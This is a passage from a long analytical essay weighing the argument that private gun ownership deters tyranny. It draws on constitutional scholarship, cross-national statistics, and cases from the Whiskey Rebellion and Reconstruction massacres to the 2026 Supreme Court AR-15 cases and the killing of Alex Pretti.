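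The slave patrols are good evidence that oppressors fear weapons in their victims' hands, but the Warsaw ghetto uprising is weaker evidence that weapons would have stopped the Holocaust. The German commander reported fewer than 20 of his men dead, which some historians think is too low, and more than 56,000 Jews captured or killed. Jews were less than one per cent of Germany's population, and in 1938 the government disarmed them while relaxing gun laws for most other Germans. Poland's army of about a million men had lost to Germany in five weeks. Kozinski could reply that armed families needed only to make each round-up slow and dangerous. That is plausible, but nobody can say how much delay would have been enough.

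Kozinski also remarked that few people saw the Third Reich coming until it was too late. That is a reason to have weapons in advance, but it also suggests that their owners might not recognise when to use them.

### Defeating a government or raising its costs

When challenged, most modern defenders retreat from Story's prediction that armed citizens would defeat a tyrant to the more modest version that French defends, in which citizens need only make tyranny too difficult to be worth attempting. Kopel writes in his Cato Institute essay that militiamen alone can rarely beat a professional army in battle, but that an army cannot always impose a dictator's will on "a vast and well-armed country". He calls the whole argument "largely theoretical", since the threat of impeachment was enough to remove Richard Nixon. The Heritage Foundation similarly claims only that modern armies sometimes fail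 to subdue opponents who have little more than small arms.

The clearest statement of the modest version is in a 1987 article by Lund, which Levinson quotes. Lund reasoned that governments weigh what they would gain by using force against what they expect to lose, so anything that raises the expected losses makes force "incrementally more unlikely". He thought this explained why a small and poorly armed nation had beaten the United States in Vietnam, and why oppressive governments almost always disarm people first.

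The principle is sound, but a small added deterrent may not change a ruler's decision. In the model from the first section, a ruler with a 0.1 chance of failure expects a gain of 60. If private guns raise his losses from fighting from 10 to 12, he still expects 58 and goes ahead. An increase this small stops only a ruler who was already close to giving up. Across many rulers and crises it might stop a few, which is all that "incrementally" means, but the benefit would be too small to notice in any one country.

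Guns also affect how a government fights. A ruler who expects gunfire may send armoured vehicles where he would otherwise have sent police with batons. Lund's reasoning covers only whether a ruler uses force, not how much.

### Who may lead the resistance

In his Cato Institute essay, Kopel adds a condition that many popular versions of the argument omit. He says the founders followed a long Christian tradition in which "intermediate magistrates", lawful officials below the ruler, were the best leaders of resistance. John Calvin told private individuals to obey even wicked kings, but held that magistrates whose office was to restrain kings betrayed the people if they failed to restrain them. In 1550 the Lutheran pastors of Magdeburg used a similar doctrine to defend their city's resistance to the emperor Charles V.

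Kopel thinks the American Revolution met the condition, because delegates of the colonies' own governments declared independence. Today he would look to state governors, preferably with the backing of their legislatures, to call out the National Guard and other able-bodied men. He dismisses the armed occupations at Wounded Knee in 1973 and at an Oregon wildlife refuge in 2016 as the work of hotheads.

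Like Hamilton's reliance on state legislatures, the requirement partly answers Kant's question about who decides. Lower officials also bring police, money and a chain of command. Levinson mentions that in 1801 several governors threatened to call out their militias if the Federalists in Congress refused to make Thomas Jefferson president. Congress chose Jefferson after 36 ballots. The threat may have helped, though historians also credit private bargaining among politicians, and the governors were threatening to use organised militias rather than unorganised citizens.

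Lower officials can also be oppressors. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock high school, until President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in the army. A president can also take the Guard from a governor who is in the right. In June 2025 President Trump took control of thousands of California's guardsmen over the governor's objection. A governor who lost the Guard would have to rely on state police and volunteers. Private guns would matter most then, though there would be little time to organize their owners into a force.

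### Athens, Tennessee, 1946

The case that defenders cite most took place in McMinn County, Tennessee. Paul Cantrell, a Democrat allied with a powerful political boss in Memphis, became the county's sheriff in 1936, and he and his successor ran the county for ten years. Deputies earned a fee for each arrest, which gave them a reason to arrest people on thin pretexts. Residents complained to federal officials about stolen elections, but the complaints had no effect. In 1946 some of the county's roughly 3,000 returning veterans put up their own candidates for local offices, and Cantrell ran for sheriff again.

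On election day, 1 August, about 200 armed deputies patrolled the polls, many of them from outside the county. One shot and wounded Tom Gillespie, an elderly black man who was trying to vote, and others detained the veterans' poll watchers. Deputies then carried ballot boxes into the county jail in Athens to count the votes in private. That night veterans took rifles and ammunition from a nearby armoury and surrounded the jail. They exchanged fire with the deputies for hours, then threw dynamite at the building, and the deputies surrendered before dawn. The fight wounded several people but killed nobody. A crowd beat some of the captured deputies and wrecked their cars before the veterans restored order. Knox Henry, the veterans' candidate, won the count for sheriff.

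This is a real case of armed citizens defeating officials who were stealing an election. It is weaker evidence for private guns, because many of the rifles belonged to the government. Deterrence also failed, since Cantrell's men knew the county was full of combat veterans and took the ballot boxes anyway. The veterans also would not have met Kopel's condition, because they had no lower official to lead them.

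The example of Athens applies best to other small places where higher authorities stay out of the fight. The deputies in the jail had no army to call on, and the state governor did not rescue them. The veterans also had a limited aim, a fair vote count, so the fighting could end once they got it. Within months, some leaders of their reform movement complained that a new political machine was replacing the old one.

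Kopel prefers another local example, the Deacons for Defense and Justice. About 20 black army veterans founded the group in Jonesboro, Louisiana, in the mid-1960s to protect their community from the Ku Klux Klan, which local police tolerated. According to his Cato Institute essay, the Deacons' patrols spread to other towns and broke the Klan's power there with hardly a shot fired. Federal lawsuits against the Klan and local police also helped, so the Deacons faced a local tyranny with the national government increasingly on their side. Madison worried instead about a tyrannical national government backed by the army.

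### How many guns civilians own

*Civilian Firearms Holdings, 2017*, the most recent worldwide count, by the Small Arms Survey in Geneva, estimates that civilians owned 857 million guns that year, about 11 for every 100 people. Americans made up 4 per cent of the world's population but owned more than 393 million of the guns, or about 46 per cent (World Economic Forum, 2018). The table combines the report's figures with ratings for the same year from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties.

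| Country | Civilian guns per 100 people | Freedom House rating |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 120.5 | Free |
| Yemen | 52.8 | Not free |
| Canada | 34.7 | Free |
| Lebanon | 31.9 | Partly free |
| Germany | 19.6 | Free |
| Iraq | 19.6 | Not free |
| Saudi Arabia | 16.7 | Not free |
| Libya | 13.3 | Not free |
| England and Wales | 4.6 | Free |
| China | 3.6 | Not free |
| Netherlands | 2.6 | Free |
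| Japan | 0.3 | Free |
| North Korea | 0.3 | Not free |
| South Korea | 0.2 | Free |

These are rough estimates. Owners had registered only 12 per cent of the world's civilian guns, according to GI-TOC's *Measuring the scope and scale of illicit arms trafficking* (2025), which still relied on the 2017 count. In the United States, federal law prohibits a central register of private guns, according to the news site The Trace. Where the Small Arms Survey had no surveys or expert estimates, it extrapolated from similar countries, which is why Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia all have the same estimate of 16.7 guns per 100 people.

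### Kopel's comparison of 59 nations

Supporters of gun rights can point to *Is there a Relationship between Guns and Freedom?* (Kopel, Moody and Nemerov, 2008), a statistical study of 59 countries. It groups the countries by gun ownership, using earlier Small Arms Survey estimates, and compares the groups' averages on Freedom House's ratings, Transparency International's index of perceived corruption, the Heritage Foundation's index of economic freedom and the World Bank's ranking of national income.

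| Countries by gun ownership | Guns per 100 people | Political and civil freedom (1 is best, 7 worst) | Freedom from corruption (10 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-armed fifth | 44.8 | 1.36 | 7.44 |
| Second fifth | 18.0 | 2.83 | 5.33 |
| Third fifth | 12.1 | 2.50 | 4.21 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 2.96 | 4.37 |
| Least-armed fifth | 2.0 | 2.25 | 4.54 |

The most-armed group of countries was the freest on average, but the pattern didn't hold below it, where the least-armed group came second. The top group's lead also depends on the cutoff. The group has 11 countries, and the twelfth most-armed, Saudi Arabia, had one of the worst freedom scores in the sample. Including it would worsen the group's average from 1.36 to 1.79.

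Kopel and colleagues found that countries with more guns tended to have less corruption, more economic freedom and more prosperity, and all three relationships were statistically significant. An increase of ten guns per 100 people was associated with a corruption score about 0.4 points better. When they left out the United States, the link with prosperity was no longer statistically significant and the link with economic freedom weakened, but the link with corruption held.

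Political and civil freedom, the outcome most relevant to tyranny, is not among the three. According to an abstract of the working paper that Kopel posted on the legal group blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the most heavily armed nations tend to have more of both. That is true of the averages, but the correlation between guns and freedom in the study's own country figures is only about 0.15, so gun ownership accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in freedom.

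Even this may only reflect wealth. The sample includes 19 of the world's top 40 countries by income, and Freedom House rated them all free, though gun ownership ranged from 0.3 per 100 people in Japan to 90 in the United States. Among the 19 countries ranked below 100th by income, the ten with more guns averaged 4.0 on the freedom scale, slightly worse than the 3.5 of the nine with fewer. These groups are too small to show that guns harm freedom in poor countries, but there is no sign here that guns protect it.

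According to the study, freedom and good government may increase gun ownership, because rich people can afford more guns and honest officials issue licences without demanding bribes. Guns might also promote freedom by helping a revolution succeed, by deterring invaders or, as Lund also believes, by making owners feel competent and responsible. But they might reduce freedom when warlords and terrorists use them against civilians. The study's firmest conclusion is that international data do not support the claim that more guns always mean less freedom.

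### Armed populations under dictators

Critics often reply with Iraq, Libya and Yemen. Iraq is a strong example, although the usual figures for it are misleading. The 2017 estimate and an earlier one of 39 guns per 100 people both date from after 2003, when Iraqis looted the army's depots. But private guns were common before that, and The New York Times reported just before the American invasion that most Iraqi households owned at least one. In March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, rebels took control of most of the country's provinces. Saddam Hussein crushed the revolt within weeks, using tanks and helicopters and killing tens of thousands of people, and stayed in power until American forces removed him in 2003.

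Libya is a poor example of privately held guns deterring a government. Muammar Gaddafi spoke of replacing the army with an "armed people", but his government kept tight control of weapons. The rebels of 2011 got most of theirs from captured depots and from soldiers who defected, and NATO aircraft helped them win. A defender of private guns could say that Libya shows why dictators keep weapons locked up. It also shows that people without many guns can get them quickly once part of the army defects.

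Yemen had one of the world's most heavily armed populations throughout Ali Abdullah Saleh's 33 years in power. Its tribes used their weapons to keep his government weak outside the cities, so private arms did check the state, but they did not make Yemen free. In 2014 the Houthis, a rebel movement from the north, captured the capital and set up a repressive government of their own. The deterrence argument usually assumes that weakening a ruler protects liberty, but in Yemen it often protected the power of whoever commanded the most fighters.

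South Korea is the reverse case, with about one private gun for every 500 people. Mass protests forced its military rulers to accept free elections in 1987. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, legislators voted it down within hours while unarmed crowds gathered outside.

The examples of these countries don't refute the modest version of the argument, that guns make tyranny less likely. Seat belts save lives even though some people who wear them die and most people who don't wear them survive. But the examples count against Kozinski's stronger suggestion that a people without guns lacks its last defence.

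### Why correlations settle so little

Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because governments choose their own gun laws. A dictator who fears revolt may confiscate weapons, while a secure democracy may let hunters keep theirs. Armed citizens would then be more common in free countries even if their guns had never deterred anyone. National averages also don't show who owns the guns. A regime that arms its supporters and disarms its victims can have the same average as a country where ownership is spread evenly.

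Wealth is just as serious a problem. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. If rich democracies almost never fall, with or without private guns, comparing them cannot show what the guns contribute.

Successful deterrence is hard to detect. If a general considers a coup and drops the idea because he fears armed resistance, he may leave no record of his reasons, and he might have dropped it anyway. Defenders can therefore credit guns with every year of freedom while critics credit elections and courts, and the absence of a coup doesn't settle the dispute.

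A better study would follow countries before and after large changes in gun ownership. Australia bought back some 650,000 guns after 1996, Britain banned most handguns in 1997, and New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons in 2019. None has become a tyranny in some 66 country-years. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the yearly risk at three divided by the number of years, or about 4.5 per cent, so this record cannot rule out a risk far higher than anyone believes these countries face. Detecting the small risks that Kozinski had in mind would take thousands of country-years.

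The data for such a study are also poor. Kopel and colleagues used an estimate of 43 guns per 100 people for Italy, but the Small Arms Survey put the figure at 14 in 2017. Italians can hardly have given up two-thirds of their guns in about ten years, so most of the change must come from better information or different methods. A later article by Kopel, Moody and Nemerov extends the comparison to 78 countries, according to *Comparative Law*, an overview of international gun research. A larger sample makes chance patterns less likely, but it cannot separate the effect of guns from the effects of wealth and government policy.

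### Why Americans say they own guns

Pollsters rarely ask gun owners whether they keep guns to resist the government. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 72 per cent of American owners gave protection as a major reason, compared with 32 per cent for hunting and 30 per cent for sport shooting. Resisting tyranny was not among the reasons Pew offered, and some owners may have had it in mind when they answered "protection". In a 2013 Rasmussen Reports poll, 65 per cent of Americans said the purpose of the right to bear arms is to make sure people can protect themselves from tyranny.

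Deterrence depends on how many gun owners a usurper expects to have to fight, whatever their reasons for buying guns, since a rifle for hunting deer can also be fired at soldiers. If only one per cent of America's roughly 80 million gun owners fought, they would number 800,000, more than half the number of troops on active duty. But people can approve of resistance in a poll without risking anything, and owners who would fight might disagree about which side was the tyrant's.

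## The objection that private arms threaten constitutional government

Critics of the armed-citizenry argument see its main danger in disagreement over which governments are tyrannical. Rifles are as useful to people who refuse to accept an election loss as to people resisting a tyrant. An armed group can frighten or overthrow a government that most voters chose, and its members will usually call that government a tyranny.

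### When part of the people acts for the whole

In *Civic Republicanism and the Citizen Militia* (1991), the law professor David Williams traced the problem to the republican writers. They trusted a militia because it included every citizen, so its interests could hardly differ from the public's. Williams argued that no such body exists today, because gun owners are only one part of the population and nothing obliges them to train with the rest or even meet them. In later work he distinguished revolution, in which a united people replaces its government, from rebellion, in which a faction attacks it, and he thought the founders' theory of arms supported only revolution.

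The old militia was less universal than this suggests, since it left out women, enslaved people and usually free black men. But Williams is right about modern owners. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 45 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican said they owned a gun, compared with 20 per cent on the Democratic side. Gun owners would be less of a threat to a usurper whom the better-armed party supported than their total number suggests, and more of a threat to an elected government which that party hated.

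Joshua Horwitz and Casey Anderson, both campaigners for gun control, argue in *Guns, Democracy, and the Insurrectionist Idea* (2009) that if individuals may decide for themselves when a tax or a regulation amounts to tyranny, everything a government does becomes suspect. They describe a business owner in Kirkwood, Missouri, who had a long quarrel with local officials and opened fire at a council meeting in 2008. He killed five people, and a sixth victim died later. At a community meeting the next day, one man called the killer "a soldier who paid the price for liberty". The remark is poor evidence of what gun owners in general believe, but it illustrates how easily people can present a private grievance as resistance to tyranny.

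Threats can also distort politics without any shooting. Gregory Magarian, another law professor, argued in *Speaking Truth to Firepower* (2012) that the First Amendment commits the United States to settling political disputes by argument, and that a constitutional right to prepare for insurrection would undermine this commitment. In April 2020, during a debate over emergency powers in the covid pandemic, men legally carrying rifles stood in the gallery above Michigan's state senators, some of whom wore bulletproof vests. The men may have thought they were reminding the government of its limits, but a legislator deciding how to vote cannot distinguish such a reminder from an attempt at intimidation.

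Defenders can reply that a lawful government has less to fear from private arms than a tyrant does, because it has willing soldiers and armed supporters and so is unlikely to lose to a faction. That is probably true of a national government with broad support. A town council or county sheriff is much more exposed, and a faction can frighten legislators into changing their votes long before it could overthrow them.

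### The Constitution's provisions against insurrection

The best-known legal version of the objection is Dennis Henigan's *Arms, Anarchy and the Second Amendment* (1991), a reply to Levinson. Henigan, a lawyer for a gun-control organisation, argued that a right to arms for use against the government contradicts the rest of the Constitution. At the time, American courts almost unanimously tied the Second Amendment to the state militias.

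Under Article I, Congress may summon the militia to enforce federal law, put down insurrections and fight off invaders. Article III makes it treason to levy war against the United States. Article IV requires the federal government to protect a state, when the state asks, against "domestic Violence". Henigan found it odd that the framers would state the government's power to defend itself so plainly but only imply a right to overthrow it, in an obscure sentence about militias. The Constitution also allows Congress to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to challenge detention in court, during a rebellion. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, bars from office anyone who swore to support the Constitution and then took part in an insurrection.

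Madison expected the militia to put down unlawful risings when Congress called on it, and also to face the federal army if the federal government turned tyrannical. These roles were compatible because the state governments would command the militia. Henigan therefore goes too far when he concludes that the militia could be a means of suppressing insurrection or an instrument of it, but not both. He makes a better argument when he discusses *Federalist 46*, where he himself points out that the states would be in command. That argument leaves room for resistance by states but doesn't support resistance by individual gun owners.

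Henigan also thought Levinson had confused the militia's members with the militia itself. Most white men belonged to it, but it was still an organisation with musters, officers and fines. Henigan compared the mistake to defining the United Nations as the "nations of the world". American Heritage makes a related point about the Militia Act of 1792, which made gun ownership a legal duty. But a duty to own a gun doesn't exclude a right to own one, and a country that relies on men to bring their own muskets has good reason to forbid anyone to confiscate them.

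Henigan's historical evidence comes mainly from Virginia's ratifying convention of 1788. George Mason warned that Congress might destroy the militia by neglecting to arm it. Patrick Henry complained that Virginia had tried for years to arm its militia fully, without success. Madison and John Marshall, the future chief justice, answered that the states could still supply weapons themselves. All four assumed that governments were responsible for arming the militia, which would make little sense if the militia were just citizens with their own guns. Henigan also notes that New Hampshire proposed a ban on disarming any citizen who had not taken part in "Actual Rebellion", and that the Constitution never included this wording.

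In *The Hidden History of the Second Amendment* (1998), Carl Bogus argued that Madison wrote the amendment to reassure Southern states that Congress would not disarm the militias they used to control enslaved people. Southern militias did help control enslaved people, but the evidence about Madison's motive is circumstantial. Pennsylvania declared a right to bear arms in 1776 and began abolishing slavery four years later, so fear of slave revolts can't explain the right everywhere.

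In *The Wrongly Read Right* (Dickinson Law Review, 2025), Aman McLeod and Jacob Jones renew the textual argument now that the Supreme Court recognises an individual right to arms. They argue that a right to arms for resisting the government conflicts with several constitutional provisions and with many founders' understanding of natural rights. They read the Second Amendment as an attempt to commit the country to a defence in which citizens took a large part. On this reading, the founders could fear standing armies and admire armed citizens without giving those citizens a legal right to fight the state.

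### Washington and the whiskey rebels

The federal government had to apply these clauses almost at once. Congress taxed whiskey in 1791, and farmers in western Pennsylvania, who distilled much of their grain, refused to pay. In July 1794 about 500 men surrounded the home of John Neville, the regional tax inspector, and burned it down after a gunfight. Many had come with their local militia companies. Their commander, James McFarlane, a veteran of the Revolution, died in the attack. Two weeks later some 7,000 people gathered outside Pittsburgh.

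Under the Militia Act, Washington could call up the militia only after a judge certified that the courts could no longer enforce the law. Supreme Court justice James Wilson did so, and Washington called up nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states. The uprising collapsed before they arrived. Juries convicted two men of treason, and Washington pardoned both.

The rebels used the language of the Revolution and many of its methods. But they were represented in Congress, and they failed Locke's test that people may use force only where they cannot appeal to the law. They eventually gained more from voting than from armed resistance, when Jefferson's party won the election of 1800 and repealed the tax in 1802. Armed resistance did have some effect, though. Officials had trouble collecting the tax on much of the frontier, including in Kentucky, where Washington sent no army. The modest version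 of the deterrence argument, in which resistance makes a policy too difficult to enforce, worked there against an elected government and a lawful tax.

The episode also supports the defenders' reply about popular governments. Most of the citizens who took up arms in 1794 did so for Washington, although some counties rioted against the call-up.

### Preparing for tyranny without a licence to rebel

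Henigan's most alarming claim is that if the Constitution gives individuals a right to resist tyranny, a court could hardly overrule their opinion that tyranny had arrived, since the court is part of the government they accuse. By his reasoning, the court would have to acquit anyone who shot an official they sincerely believed was abusing power. Locke could leave that judgment to each person's conscience and to heaven, but a criminal court can't because it has to reach a verdict.

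Most defenders argue that the Constitution protects keeping weapons in case of tyranny, but not using them to rebel. Kopel's view that revolution is an inherent right outside the Constitution fits this reply, as does Kozinski's description of the Second Amendment as a doomsday provision. On this reading, the government could prosecute every rebel for treason but could not disarm the population beforehand. Rebels would act at their own risk, as the Americans did in 1776, and no court would have to decide whether a revolution was justified. The law treats self-defence similarly, since the right to own a pistol doesn't determine whether a particular shooting was lawful.

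This refutes the claim that insurrectionist theory must excuse assassins, but not Henigan's other argument. A constitutional right limits what an elected majority may do, so a right to prepare for insurrection limits the majority's power to prevent one. Preparing to fight an army requires training, leaders and heavier weapons than rifles, so the same reasoning seems to protect private armies and rocket launchers.

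In *Presser v. Illinois* (1886), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that prohibited unofficial military companies from drilling or parading with arms without a licence from the governor. Herman Presser belonged to a society of German-speaking workers in Chicago, many of them socialists, who had armed themselves because they expected violence from employers and the police. In 1879 he rode at the head of about 400 men marching through the city with rifles, and a court fined him ten dollars. The justices held that the Second Amendment restricted only the federal government, and that states could regulate military organisation and drill in any case. They added that no state could disarm its people so completely as to deprive the United States of a militia, a remark that supporters of gun rights still cite.

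A century later, a Texas branch of the Ku Klux Klan ran military training camps and harassed Vietnamese immigrants who fished along the Gulf Coast. The Klansmen argued that the Second Amendment protected their private force. A federal judge rejected the argument and stopped the training. Henigan asks how a believer in the insurrectionist theory could have objected if the Klansmen had been training to fight officials who were desegregating schools, in the sincere belief that desegregation was tyranny.

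Most defenders accept *Presser* and limit the right to individual ownership. Armed citizens then may not lawfully organise until the crisis comes, although Hamilton and Madison thought organisation would make them effective. Kopel's requirement that governors lead the resistance avoids part of this difficulty, because a state can lawfully train its own forces. It also brings the argument close to the old state-militia reading, in which privately held guns matter less.

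*Retail Rebellion and the Second Amendment* (2011), by the legal scholar Darrell Miller, asks when one person may shoot one police officer, if self-defence is the core of the right and a threat can come from officials as well as criminals. Indiana's supreme court faced a version of this question the same year and ruled that residents had no right to resist even an unlawful police entry into their homes. In 2012 the legislature changed the law to allow reasonable force in some such cases, which are close to Locke's example of the officer who breaks into a house. But a jury could still decide afterwards whether the resistance was reasonable, so the resident's own judgment was not final.

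### What the Supreme Court said about tyranny in Heller

In *Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected much of Henigan's reading of the text. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the five-justice majority, held that "a free State" meant a free country, not the individual states, and that the militia was the body of able-bodied men, whether or not a government had organised them. He wrote that the founders had valued such a militia partly because men who are trained and organised are "better able to resist tyranny". He added that both sides in the ratification debates thought the militia might be needed to oppose "an oppressive military force if the constitutional order broke down".

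Scalia's opinion in *Heller* gives rebels no defence in court. Horwitz and Anderson concluded that the Court had recognised an individual right to insurrection, and Bogus thought it had endorsed the insurrectionist idea, but both readings overstate the ruling. Scalia used resistance to tyranny to explain why the founders wrote down the right to bear arms, but he called self-defence its central component. The Court struck down a ban on handguns in the home because Americans choose handguns to protect themselves there. Scalia also accepted that *Presser* allows states to prohibit private paramilitary groups.

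In District of Columbia v. Heller, Justice Scalia addressed the objection that modern weapons have made the militia obsolete. He wrote that an effective militia today might need "sophisticated arms that are highly unusual in society at large", and that perhaps no quantity of small arms would be useful against bombers and tanks. He held that this poor fit between the amendment's stated purpose and the right it protects "cannot change our interpretation of the right". Because the right does not depend on whether private guns still work as a check on tyranny, the ruling is not evidence that they do.

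Scalia wrote that the amendment protects weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes but not "dangerous and unusual" ones. If the amendment's aim were to let citizens resist an army, a weapon's usefulness in war should count in its favour. Henigan had mocked this theory for implying that machine guns deserve more protection than single-shot rifles. The Court avoided that result by basing protection on a weapon's popularity among civilians, a test that tends to exclude the weapons a modern militia would most want.

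### The AR-15 cases

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear challenges to two bans on the AR-15 and similar rifles, which fire one bullet for each pull of the trigger. Cook County, Illinois, passed its ban in 1993, and Connecticut passed its ban after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Appeals courts had upheld both. The question in the Court's *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL* (2026) is whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess "AR-15 platform and similar semiautomatic rifles". The challengers in the Connecticut case, *Grant v. Higgins*, had proposed a question that described the rifles as in common use, but the justices did not adopt it, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/27/2026* (2026).

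The Court heard the cases on 2 December 2026, and Cruise (2026), in *The Supreme Court Heard the AR-15 Case*, expects a ruling by next summer. The Cook County case may end without one. Its lead plaintiff, Cutberto Viramontes, withdrew in November, leaving Christopher Khaya as the only individual challenger, and the case is now *Khaya v. Cook County*. The county argues that Khaya has no standing to sue because he wants a different rifle, and the justices put off that issue until after the argument. Connecticut's case does not depend on Khaya's standing, and Seidel, in *Assault Weapons Ban Case Could Hinge on Two 2nd Amendment Rulings*, notes that the Court could in effect strike down such bans nationwide even without the Cook County case.

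The dispute in court was mostly about how much a weapon's popularity and danger should matter. According to Reason's *SCOTUS seems inclined to overturn AR-15 bans* (2026), Peter Patterson, for the challengers, argued that governments may not ban weapons that people commonly use for lawful purposes. Elizabeth Prelogar, for Connecticut and Cook County, said legislatures should be able to ban "unusually dangerous" weapons however many people own them. The same article reports that Chief Justice John Roberts said the common-use test "doesn't seem to make much sense", and that Justice Elena Kagan objected that it would make a weapon's constitutional status depend on how quickly governments act. Under that test, a state could ban a rifle before it became common but not afterward.

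Reporters differed on how the justices were leaning. Reason counted five who seemed inclined to strike the bans down, including Amy Coney Barrett. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans*, also found the Court generally sceptical of the bans, but thought Roberts and Barrett were unwilling to embrace the challengers' arguments. CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* called the division close.

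The older argument about arms and liberty did reach the Court in a brief from an outside supporter of the challengers. Cavedon, Neily and Greenberg (2026), in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, argue that the amendment protects arms for a "reserve militia" as well as for self-defence, and that AR-15s suit that militia. They say such rifles help to secure "constitutional freedom", and they cite *Federalist 46*. They also try to rebut the objection, which Henigan pressed, that protecting militia weapons would lead to absurd results. The federal appeals court that covers Illinois had reasoned the opposite way in 2023, when it let the state ban the AR-15. It held that the amendment does not cover weapons suited mainly to military use, and that the AR-15 was too close to the army's M16.

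The federal government, Tennessee, Kansas and 25 other states sided with the challengers, according to a list of filings by the Firearms Policy Coalition, one of the plaintiffs. If the challengers won, far more Americans would be free to own these rifles. But a ruling based on common use would not settle whether the owners could or should resist a government.

### Colfax and Wilmington

The critics' best historical evidence comes from the American South after the Civil War, where armed white groups repeatedly attacked governments that black citizens had helped to elect.

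After Louisiana's 1872 election, rival parties claimed the state government and many local offices. The federal government recognised the Republican governor, and in Grant Parish his supporters, most of them black, occupied the courthouse at Colfax to keep his officials in their posts. On Easter Sunday, 13 April 1873, about 150 white men attacked with rifles and a small cannon, led by Christopher Columbus Nash, who claimed to be the lawful sheriff. They set the courthouse on fire. The attackers lost three men and killed between 60 and 150 black men, shooting many of them after they had surrendered.

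Federal prosecutors won three convictions, but in *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876) the Supreme Court threw them out. It held, among other things, that the Second Amendment restrained only the federal government and gave citizens no protection against one another. By then, white paramilitaries had also attacked the state government. In September 1874 several thousand members of the White League defeated the police and the state militia in New Orleans and held the city for three days, until federal troops restored the governor.

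In Wilmington, North Carolina, armed attackers permanently overthrew the city government. A coalition of mostly black Republicans and white Populists governed the city. Its officials were not up for election in November 1898, but white Democrats declared that they would never again accept rule "by men of African origin". On 10 November a crowd of perhaps 2,000 armed men burned the office of the city's black newspaper. They killed at least 14 black residents and possibly more than 60, then forced the mayor and aldermen to resign at gunpoint and installed their own leader as mayor. Neither the governor nor President McKinley restored the old government. Two years later, North Carolina adopted a literacy test and a poll tax for voters, and the number of registered black voters fell from about 126,000 in 1896 to about 6,100 in 1902.

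These attackers saw themselves as acting legitimately. Nash's men claimed to be a sheriff's posse, and the Wilmington Democrats called their statement a White Declaration of Independence. They were armed, organised and sincerely convinced of misrule, as many versions of the deterrence argument require, and they used their arms and organisation to take away other people's right to vote.

Defenders of gun rights take the same events as evidence that the victims needed more guns. After the Civil War, Southern states passed laws to keep guns from freed slaves, and in 1898 Wilmington's merchants refused to sell weapons to black customers while white residents stocked up. Ida B. Wells, the black journalist who documented lynchings, wrote in 1892 that "a Winchester rifle should have a place of honor in every black home". She cited Jacksonville, Florida, and Paducah, Kentucky, where armed black men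 had prevented lynchings.

Horwitz and Anderson accept that the victims had every right to arm themselves, but argue that a few more guns would not have held off the Klan for long. They blame the government's unwillingness to enforce the law against private violence. Colfax partly supports their argument, since many of the men in the courthouse had guns and lost to a better-armed force. South Carolina in 1871 supports it more strongly. President Grant suspended habeas corpus in nine counties there and sent troops who arrested hundreds of Klansmen, and the Klan in the state collapsed. But the victims had no control over whether federal protection came. Once Washington had stopped sending troops, a rifle might be all they had, and Wells's examples suggest that it sometimes worked against a mob.

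### The Deacons for Defense

The Deacons for Defense and Justice, the black veterans who guarded their communities in Louisiana in the 1960s, are the strongest counterexample to the view that private arms only threaten democracy. Their best-known chapter was in Bogalusa, a mill town where the Klan was strong and the police did little to restrain it. In July 1965 a white crowd attacked a civil rights march there, and a Deacon named Henry Austin shot one of the attackers, who survived. The federal government then took both the Klan and the local police to court. The historian Lance Hill argues in *The Deacons for Defense* (2004) that the prospect of more armed clashes forced the federal government to enforce the Civil Rights Act.

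If Hill is right, the Deacons' guns worked partly by bringing in the strong government that Horwitz and Anderson favour. The guns also protected people until that government arrived.

Their attitudes to elections distinguish the Deacons from the Wilmington crowd better than the labels "defensive" and "aggressive" do, because almost every armed group says it is defending itself. The Deacons protected people who were trying to vote and to use rights that Congress had already passed into law, and they did not try to take office themselves. The men at Wilmington took offices they had not won and then supported laws to stop their opponents from voting. By this standard, the veterans at Athens in 1946, who wanted an honest count, resemble the Deacons. The standard is much easier to apply afterwards, however, than while two armed crowds are accusing each other of stealing an election.

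### The killing of Alex Pretti

On 24 January 2026, federal immigration officers shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, on a street in Minneapolis. The government had sent thousands of officers to the area for an immigration crackdown, and Pretti was filming some of them with his phone. He had a pistol at his waist and a Minnesota permit to carry it. Bystanders' videos show him stepping in after an officer pushes a woman. Officers then spray him with a chemical irritant, and several wrestle him to the ground. One officer appears to take the pistol away just before others open fire. The videos do not show Pretti drawing it.

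The Department of Homeland Security said Pretti had approached officers with a handgun and violently resisted when they tried to disarm him. Senior officials described him as a terrorist or a would-be killer of police. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, said people could not bring loaded guns to protests, although Minnesota law does not prohibit permit holders from doing so. President Trump said Pretti should not have been carrying a gun. Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor in California, warned that officers would probably be legally justified in shooting anyone who approached them with a gun.

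Gun-rights groups disagreed with the administration on this point. The National Rifle Association called Essayli's statement "dangerous and wrong" and asked for a full investigation, though it also blamed Minnesota's Democratic leaders for stirring up hostility to federal officers. Gun Owners of America, the Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus and some Republicans in Congress, including Thomas Massie of Kentucky, defended the right to carry a gun at a protest. Democrats who usually want stricter gun laws stressed that Pretti had a permit. Many partisans had taken the opposite positions in 2020, when Kyle Rittenhouse, a teenager with a rifle, shot three men, two of them fatally, during unrest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. A jury later accepted that he had acted in self-defence.

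Pretti's death shows that a lawfully carried gun can fail to protect its owner from officials and can become their justification for killing him. It also supports the critics' view that people judge an armed citizen partly by whose side he seems to be on. But some groups rejected the administration's account of gun law, which is evidence that this partisanship has limits.

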